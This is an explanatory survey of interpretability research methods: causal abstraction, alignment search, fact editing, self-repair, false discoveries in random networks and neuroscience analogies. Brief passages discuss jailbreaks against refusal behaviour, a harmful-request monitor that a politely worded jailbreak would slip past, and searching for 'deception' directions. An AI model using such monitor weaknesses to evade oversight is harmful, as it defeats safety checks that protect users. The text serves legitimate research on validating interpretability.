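| What the location contributes | Swap from (4, 5, 6) | Swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
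| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the first swap shows only how many of the numbers the location contributes, and the second shows which ones. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a researcher could try every swap. If all of them give the predicted output, and the matching swaps for c do too, the high-level model is a correct abstraction of the network. For language tasks, researchers can test only a sample.

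This is a stricter test than a probe. A probe might read c accurately from a location where the swap from (4, 7, 9) gives 14, which shows that the network doesn't use c from there. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

Since perfect agreement is rare, researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this share to measure how faithfully the high-level model describes the network. The share needs a baseline, because if a task has two possible answers and half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a location that has no effect on the output scores 50%.

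Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of the answers right, and its internal steps partly matched those of a logical algorithm. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such match. This suggests that the BERT-based model had learned some of the logic, though not all of it.

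A hypothesis may also hold for some inputs and fail for others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. At each layer, it compares high-level models in which the network has so far added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. It then assigns different models to different inputs. The combination is more accurate than any single model, but its accuracy falls as it covers more inputs.

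### Searching for the right directions

Swapping whole neurons can fail even when the hypothesis is right, because a network may represent a variable as a direction that runs across several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden neurons:

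h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The model outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. On (1, 1) the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output is "true". The other three inputs give sums of at most 1.28, so the output is "false".

If h₁ holds p, as a researcher might think, copying h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should change p from 0 to 1 and make the answer "true". The new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis appears to fail. But the weights have only rotated the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back, the two coordinates are p and q again. Copying the first coordinate from the run on (1, 1) then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating forward gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

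In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it. For a swap from a source run into a base run, it replaces the base activation with

h′ = R⁻¹ [ P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base ]

R is the rotation, P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I − P does the opposite. The formula rotates both activations, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, training changes only this alignment, not the network or the high-level model.

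Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks, but found different mechanisms when they looked more closely. In one task, the network received four items and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. It represented "the first two match" as a separate variable, which the researchers could not split into representations of the two items. In the other task, the answer depended on whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The researchers could split the supposed variable for "implies" into a representation of each word. Similarly, a location that stores a and b separately passes every test for a + b that intervenes on the whole location, as long as later layers add them.

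Researchers have since applied these methods to much larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used a version of alignment search to study how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, determines whether a price falls within a given range. The results supported an algorithm with two yes-or-no steps, one for each end of the range. *MIB* compares methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Alignment search did best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

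Llama-3.1-405B is one of the largest models tested with interchange interventions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how models answer questions about what a character believes in short stories where two characters change the contents of containers, sometimes without seeing what the other has done. The researchers worked out a mechanism in a 70-billion-parameter model and found the same pattern of results in the 405-billion-parameter one. But each experiment on the larger model used only 80 samples, so a success rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The researchers also lacked the computing power to swap selected directions in that model, so its results show which activations carry the information but not which directions within them do.

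### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show how easily a claim can go beyond its evidence. In their example, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply when it should refuse.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
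| Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| On one successful jailbreak, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Sparse autoencoders and feature labels, like the probe, supply only associations. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, so it can show that the behaviour changes on the tested prompts under the chosen type of ablation. If adding a direction makes the model refuse more often, then the direction can control refusal, though it might do so by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

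The counterfactual level is the most disputed. An example of a counterfactual question is whether a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had contained its activation from "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's framework, answering this takes three steps: inferring the background conditions of the original run, changing the activation, and calculating the new output under those same conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural causal model needed for the other two.

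This objection seems too strict for a question about one activation. Karimi treats a network's layers and outputs as the variables of a structural causal model, and the prompt and any random numbers as its background conditions. On that definition, a researcher who keeps the prompt and random numbers the same has already done the first step, and running the network completes the third. The objection is stronger when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, the researcher has to know which change to the activations corresponds to recognising harm, and rerunning the network doesn't reveal this.

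Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In about 54% of them, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. A language model assigned the levels, with some human checking. Seven language models given identical instructions for the same task produced figures from 34% to 66%. The result also depends heavily on how verbs such as "encodes" are classified. The study's instructions count "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while a checklist in the same paper counts it as a claim of association. The study is evidence that the field lacks agreed terms. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the findings themselves are unreliable.

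### Finding a fact and changing it

If patching locates the part of a model that supplies a fact, that part seems the obvious place to change the fact. Kevin Meng and co-authors followed this reasoning in 2022, using causal tracing, a form of patching in which a researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restores one activation at a time. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers tended to have the largest effects. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites the weights of one such MLP so that the model gives a new answer.

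ROME works, but apparently not because tracing finds the right layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and co-authors, compares tracing results with editing success for each fact. Edits to the early and middle layers often succeeded even when tracing pointed to other layers, and success was essentially unrelated to the tracing results. This held across several models, datasets, editing methods and ways of locating facts. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to success for one kind, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

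The two results are compatible because tracing measures which activations carry a fact in the original run, while an edit only has to change the answer. Suppose layer 15 normally adds 5 to the score for "Paris". An edit to layer 6 that adds 9 to the score for "Rome" would change the answer, even if layer 6 played no part in recalling Paris.

A successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour comes from. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch described a case in which the best available edits at randomly chosen locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model did.

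Localisation can still help when a researcher wants an edit to do more than change the answer to one question. In 2024, Phillip Guo and co-authors distinguished the parts of a model that look up a fact from other parts that affect the answer. Edits to the lookup parts held up better when the question format changed, were harder to undo with further training, and had fewer side effects. This suggests that the method of localisation matters, and that testing edits with only one question format can miss the benefits of localisation.

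### Whether a useful method needs a mechanism

ROME's success supports a pragmatic view of interpretability. If an edit, a probe or a steering direction works, its users may not need to know whether it corresponds to a mechanism in the model. The DeepMind team's proposal to judge research by its results on measurable tasks reflects this view.

Joshi and colleagues reply that users need a method to keep working under new conditions. Success on a test task is evidence of that only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test and fail later. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, steering directions that have different effects on unfamiliar prompts, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data.

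Suppose every harmful request in a test set contains alarming words. One direction in the model's activations might represent harmful requests and another alarming words, and a monitor using either would do equally well on this test set. But a politely worded jailbreak would get past only the monitor that relies on alarming words. Testing more prompts of the original kind would not reveal the difference. The researcher needs harmful requests in calm language and harmless ones in alarming language, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

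A pragmatic researcher could run that test too, without any causal theory, but stating the rival explanations shows which test to run. Joshi and colleagues go further and recommend methods with mathematical guarantees about which variables they can recover. One of these, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, and the theory predicts this failure.

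Joshi and colleagues also argue that different uses need different guarantees. Steering may require identifying only the right group of directions, while editing a fact requires identifying the individual directions. But every guarantee depends on assumptions about the data, and users would have to check that these hold under the conditions they care about. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing under varied conditions meets part of the need. They have not yet shown that their framework can predict which changes in conditions will make a method fail.

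## Why several explanations can pass the same test

Suppose a network receives an input X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. If a researcher sets only A to zero, B still carries X and the output stays the same. Setting only B to zero also changes nothing. A search that ablates one part at a time and keeps only the parts whose ablation changes the output will keep neither, so it finds no circuit. But setting both parts to zero makes the output always 0.

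*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, uses this example to illustrate overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. A search such as ACDC avoids the empty circuit because it keeps earlier removals in place while it tests the next part. But the result then depends on the order of the tests, because the search discards whichever of A and B it tests first and keeps the other.

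To check a finished circuit, researchers usually remove the rest of the network and see whether the output stays the same. A circuit with only A passes this test, as does one with only B and one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out just the circuit with both, which is the only complete description of the network. No general preference can choose between A and B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. A better experiment is to set X = 0, force A or B to 1, and compare the output with what each circuit predicts.

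| Proposed circuit | Reproduces the output by itself | Prediction with A forced to 1 | Prediction with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | No | 0 | 0 |
| A | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 in both experiments, so only the circuit with both parts fits the results. Identifiability means that the available evidence is consistent with only one explanation, or one well-defined class of explanations. Here, ablation alone doesn't make the circuit identifiable, but the two extra experiments do. These experiments are easy to choose because we know how the network works. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which parts can replace which others.

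### Self-repair in language models

Kevin Wang and colleagues found this kind of compensation in 2022, in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences like "John gave a drink to". Three of its attention heads copy the right name to the output, and when a researcher ablates all three, later heads make up for part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to two heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is already about to repeat. Once the copying heads are gone, these two have less to suppress, so part of the recovery comes from reduced suppression rather than from backup heads taking over the copying.

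McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared what each layer adds directly to the answer's score with how far the score falls when they ablate the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more than before. This redundancy can't come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups, because the model was trained without it.

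Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair when averaged over a million tokens, as did heads in models of other sizes and families. The amount varied so much between tokens that researchers can't correct for it with a fixed percentage. On some tokens, the model restored almost none of the lost score, and on others the score ended up higher than before the ablation.

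Some of this recovery involves no other head or MLP. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

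Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, a drop of less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair. A surprisingly small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence of a second pathway.

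### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Ablation can miss an important part of a network, and patching can make a part seem important when it isn't. Suppose a network has three neurons, P = x, Q = x and R = 0, and outputs P + 2R. Only P contributes to the output. Q also copies x, but the output doesn't depend on it. R would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is always zero.

A researcher runs this network on x = −1, which gives an output of −1, and patches a direction that combines Q and R equally, using its value from the run on x = 1. The sum Q + R is −1 in the original run and 1 in the other, so the patch raises it by 2, adding 1 to each neuron. R is now 1, and the output becomes −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. Patching P would give the same output, so the researcher may conclude that the network carries x along the combined direction.

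Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described illusions of this kind in 2023. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect, such as distributed alignment search, are especially prone to them. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied that the directions these methods find still let researchers predict and control the output. That is enough for steering the model, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its original answer, because neither Q nor R contributed to that answer.

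In this example, the patch gives R a value it never has in normal use. Ablation can also push activations outside their usual range. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the divisor S on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output reduced S on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the head's output on an unrelated text did so on 90.66%. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token, although the head had been promoting that token. Someone who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the head had been lowering that score. Copying values from real text keeps each part within its normal range, but it can still produce combinations of values that never occur together.

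### Counting the explanations of a small network

These examples have one or two rival explanations each. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many there are in practice, using networks small enough to check every candidate. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

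They began with the approach that starts from circuits, running every possible circuit by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the assignments of logic gates to neurons that were consistent with the activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Out of 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates, they chose two and tested them with interchange interventions on every group of neurons. They found 159 places where the network passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

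Two circuits in different places can both be real if the network computes XOR twice. But the interpretations of a single circuit conflict because they assign different gates to the same neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one is right, and Méloux and colleagues question whether anyone should reject an explanation for having one more neuron than another.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so any test has few cases to check. A richer task might therefore yield far fewer explanations. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates together, the number of explanations did fall, but only up to four gates. Making the network larger increased the number.

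| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one when it started from algorithms. The researchers undercounted the explanations because they skipped the larger circuits. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and listed the circuits in its last few layers. They found 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

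### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction is the claim that an algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions. It should be harder to satisfy by accident, but that depends on how freely the researcher may translate between the two. Distributed alignment search allows a rotation of the activations before each swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the translation, which they call an alignment map, be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, with a perfect score on interchange interventions.

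Suppose that one layer of the network that adds three digits, a, b and c, holds only a code number for each input, and that a researcher wants to show that this layer computes a + b. An unrestricted map can look up the code number and list a + b, a and c. For (1, 2, 3) the list is 3, 1, 3. The researcher replaces the first entry with the value from (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The new list, 9, 1, 3, belongs to the input (1, 8, 3), so the map converts it back to the code number for that input and the network outputs 12. The hypothesis predicts this output, but the map computed a + b, not the layer. A network that adds b and c first, or looks up every answer in a table, would pass the test in the same way.

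The theorem depends on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must solve the task. Each layer must keep different inputs distinguishable, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation in that layer. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to satisfying these conditions.

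A perfect map might exist and still be impossible to find, so they trained maps on real networks. They tested language models on the John and Mary task, using the hypothesis that the model represents the order in which the names appear. With a powerful non-linear map, Pythia models with random weights scored close to 100% on the test. These models can't do the task at all, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. But training did not always find a map. On a different task, which involves judging whether pairs of items match, one of the algorithms stayed at around 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small.

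Restricting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, removes much of this freedom. For the largest language model Sutter and colleagues tested, which had 410 million parameters, the linear score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But this restriction assumes that models represent concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that they represent some concepts non-linearly. On the matching task, linear maps suggested that the intermediate results became hard to find in the third layer, while non-linear maps found them in every layer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which of these results to believe. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they can learn part of the task themselves.

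Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs gives better protection. The non-linear maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. A map that works like a lookup table has no entry for a new name, but one that reflects the model's own computation should still work.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and co-authors put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon that appeared to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. With 10,000 volumes and a threshold that noise passes once in 1,000 tests, about ten volumes will pass by chance. Researchers can prevent this by using a stricter threshold when they run more tests.

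*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question. Its first demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations have the same cause as the salmon's, and a stricter threshold would remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can learn that the pattern left by "awful" goes with a negative review.

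Other methods have also produced convincing results on random networks. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and co-authors replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared its saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter, before and after. The maps from some methods hardly changed, though those from plain gradients did change. In 2025, Thomas Heap and co-authors trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that many features still looked interpretable. A feature that fires on a particular word is easy to label, and it can exist in a random network because the word is in the input.

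The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample of prompts, or is one lucky success among thousands of tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind predicts the network badly |
| Non-identifiability | A alone and B alone both reproduce the output |
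| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe reads sentiment from a layer, and the researcher reports that the layer computes sentiment |

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems because more data can't solve it, and traces it to overdetermination and underspecification. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene, such as ablation and circuit discovery. Underspecification, in which many different models fit the same observations equally well, mainly affects methods that only predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. For example, the monitor for harmful requests and the monitor for alarming words did equally well on the same test set.

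Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, such as only simple probes, and overdetermination by running more kinds of experiment. The alignment-map result is a partial exception, because its main remedy is to allow fewer explanations even though the method it concerns uses interventions.

### Comparing a network with random ones

The simplest safeguard is to run the same analysis on many networks with random weights and see how often they do as well as the trained one. If a researcher uses R random networks and k of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

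p = (1 + k) / (R + 1)

If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks.

- Sentiment: every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random networks. The later layers came closest.
- Parts of speech: the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks, but by far less than they beat guessing. Much of the information was already in the vectors for individual words.
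- Location: the vectors for place names predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer of a small Pythia model. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while trained layers raised it slightly, so by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

The trained BERT may still contain information about sentiment, but these results show that a probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the layers computed that information. A random control would also have revealed the problem with unrestricted alignment maps, since a perfect score on the trained network means little if random networks also get one. But the control can't show that the model uses the information it contains, and it can't distinguish circuit A from circuit B, because both easily beat a random network.

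The paper argues that such controls need not take much compute. Some take a single forward pass, and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. Running 20 controls is reasonable for a probe, which trains in seconds. But for a sparse autoencoder, each random network needs a new dictionary, so 20 controls would multiply the training compute by 21.

### Reporting uncertainty

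The paper also recommends that researchers report how much an explanation varies when they repeat the analysis with other prompts, random seeds or settings. This is needed to address estimation error. The paper cites work in which small experimental choices changed the circuits that a discovery method returned, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds share only a minority of their features.

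A stable result can still be arbitrary. A search that always tests A before B will return B every time, whatever the prompts, so its measured uncertainty will be zero. To reveal the problem, a researcher would also have to vary the order of the tests. The paper therefore calls for reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, not just one. For the two-part network, researchers who had only done ablation could conclude only that A, B or both could be the circuit. Nobody can list every explanation for a large model, so researchers can at best report a sample.

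### Changing several parts together

Joint interventions address overdetermination directly. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small because they ablated the copying heads together and the model still performed well. Neuroscientists use the same strategy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a region that mice use to plan movements. The region's activity soon recovered when they silenced it in one half of the brain, but did not recover in time for the movement when they silenced it in both. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

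Testing every combination is impractical in a large model. The 80-layer model from the earlier calculation has 6,400 heads, and ablating them all one at a time takes 53 minutes on one chip. Testing all of the approximately 20 million pairs would take four months, and testing all groups of three would take almost 700 years.

Patching components as well as ablating them takes less computation. In the two-part network, forcing A to 1 when X is 0 reveals A's role in one run, even though B is still working. Patches can still miss backups that become active only on certain prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate these pathways.

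### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. In 2023, David Lindner and co-authors released Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into transformer weights. These weights look very different from those of trained models. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and co-authors released InterpBench, a set of more realistic transformers that they trained to follow chosen algorithms.

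*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark from 2025, includes a network of this kind, so it can measure how many of the true connections a method recovers. Its other models are ordinary language models whose true circuits nobody knows, so for those it measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, a test that A alone and B alone would both pass.

Testing explanations on networks with known mechanisms is the best available check for misspecification and for mismatches between measurements and claims, because researchers can compare the explanation with the right answer. These tests are less informative about overdetermination. InterpBench trains its networks so that parts outside the chosen circuit cannot affect the output, which removes the redundancy that makes ordinary models hard to explain. A method could do well on these networks and still miss half the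 circuit in a model with backup pathways. A harder benchmark would include two pathways, each sufficient to produce the output, and give full marks only to methods that find both.

Even when researchers plant a known mechanism in a network, other explanations may pass the same test. For example, a researcher could fit an unrestricted alignment map for a different algorithm to that network. So a benchmark can show that a method tends to find the planted mechanism, but not that the method's criterion would rule out other explanations.

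### Does the problem grow with the model?

The clearest evidence that the problem worsens with size comes from the logic-gate networks, where the number of explanations grew by a factor of thousands as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Nobody has repeated the full count on a language model, because it has far too many circuits to enumerate. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not hold for larger models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show that it does.

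The claim that larger language models have more incompatible explanations is a conjecture. A larger model has more parts and so more possible circuits. But it also has to handle a much wider range of prompts, and predicting the effects of interventions on all of them is a harder test than reproducing four outputs, so fewer explanations may pass. The number of explanations fell when small networks learned several gates, which is weak evidence for this second effect. Self-repair occurs in models of many sizes, but Rushing and Nanda found no simple rule for its strength. Non-linear maps fitted random Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, but current commercial models are far larger.

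The answer may also depend on how detailed the explanations are. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, even though different heads performed its steps. They also cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders in which individual features changed between training runs but the groups of directions they covered were reproducible. Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only what all the explanations that fit the evidence have in common. In the two-part network, the three explanations (A alone, B alone, and both together) share the claim that the network passes X to its output unchanged. They differ on what would happen if someone removed A, which matters to a developer who wants to stop the behaviour.

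## Applying the methods and theories of neuroscience to artificial networks

Interpretability researchers often borrow methods from neuroscientists, who encountered redundant pathways and misleading lesions long before language models existed. Those methods are hard to validate on brains because nobody has a correct explanation of a brain to compare the results with. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tests them on a chip that engineers fully understand.

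### Lesions and recordings in a computer chip

The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, in enough detail for a simulation to run games. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds numbers consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful method should lead towards this description.

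Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they studied the chip only as it started each game. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. The published counts of transistors, grouped by the effect of disabling them, add up to one more than the number on the chip.

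| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to one game. Suppose one transistor helps the adder carry a 1, and of the games tested, only Donkey Kong needs a carry before its first frame. Disabling that transistor stops only Donkey Kong, so someone who didn't know how the chip works might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The result of the intervention is correct, but the label is wrong, because disabling the transistor would also stop any other game that needs the carry.

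They also measured tuning, which is how a neuron's activity varies with a property of the outside world. They counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted the count against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting brightness, and their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A probe can mislead in the same way when it reads a variable that the network doesn't use.

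Other methods found real structure. One grouped the transistors into types by their connections, and some of these types matched functions such as storing a value, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Another compressed all the activity into six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A third tested whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but it missed an effect in the opposite direction. None of these results revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

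Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors, since neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and brain regions are more specialised than parts of this chip. But they argue that the chip should be easier to understand, because it is small, has no noise and allows any experiment. They also acknowledge that their lesion experiments would have been much more informative if they had controlled the code that the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat a single calculation.

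Interpretability researchers do have that control, because they can write two prompts that differ in only one respect. Copying values between two runs of the same addition might well have revealed the adder. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring a part's function from a lesion or a tuning curve alone, but weaker evidence against patching experiments that test a specific hypothesis.

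### Marr's levels and a verb

Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. The neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding a system requires both this kind of knowledge and measurements of its parts. He distinguished three levels of analysis, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate with a language model that completes sentences grammatically. Given "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

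- At the computational level, the question is what the system does and why. Here, it chooses a verb form that agrees with the subject.
- At the algorithmic level, the question is which steps and representations it uses. It might find the subject, determine that it is plural and choose a plural verb.
- At the implementation level, the question is which parts carry out those steps, such as a set of neurons that represent whether the subject is plural.

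A model could also use a cruder algorithm that matches the verb to the nearest noun. Both algorithms produce "The keys are", but the crude one produces "The keys to the cabinet is". A researcher who knows the task can therefore choose prompts that distinguish the two algorithms, and can work out from each algorithm what to look for inside the network. If the model finds the subject, copying the activation that represents "plural" from a run on "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet" should change "is" to "are". It also helps to know the implementation, because attention can fetch information about "keys" directly when the model reaches the verb, so the model doesn't have to carry it forward word by word.

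In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many interpretability studies find a part with a causal effect and call it a mechanism without specifying what it does. They suggest that this may be why causal tracing was a poor guide to editing facts. Researchers had located the MLPs that carry a fact, but had not set out step by step how the model produces the answer. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood each structure's role better only after they had proposed a series of computational steps.

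Vilas and colleagues also question describing a network's smallest parts first and building up from there without a prior theory. Researchers still have to choose the parts, the prompts and the behaviour, and those choices contain assumptions that nobody then tests. Complete wiring diagrams of brains were supposed to lead to explanations of cognition in this way, but critics say they have delivered much less than promised. For example, as He and colleagues point out, scientists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone doesn't explain how the worm behaves.

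He and colleagues think that interpretability research most neglects the computational level. When studying deception, most researchers look for the circuits or representations involved, while fewer ask what counts as a lie by an AI system or which features of a prompt determine whether the system will deceive. Without answers, a researcher who finds a "deception" direction may not notice that the direction is equally active when the model writes fiction.

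Marr's levels help researchers sort their questions, but they don't show whether an answer is right. Interchange interventions can test whether a network's parts carry out a proposed algorithm, but only if researchers restrict the alignment map.

### From a correlation to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues present the lessons of neuroscience as a sequence of inferences, each needing its own evidence. Every inference depends on how the researcher measures the system, so they treat the choice of measurement as part of the evidence.

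The first step in the sequence is choosing what to study. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about a task from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron selective for that information. In artificial networks, too, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance, though other studies have found interpretable units that affect behaviour. Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice of which neurons, features or circuits to study is itself a hypothesis.

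After finding what information a system contains, the next step is to determine which of it the system uses. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

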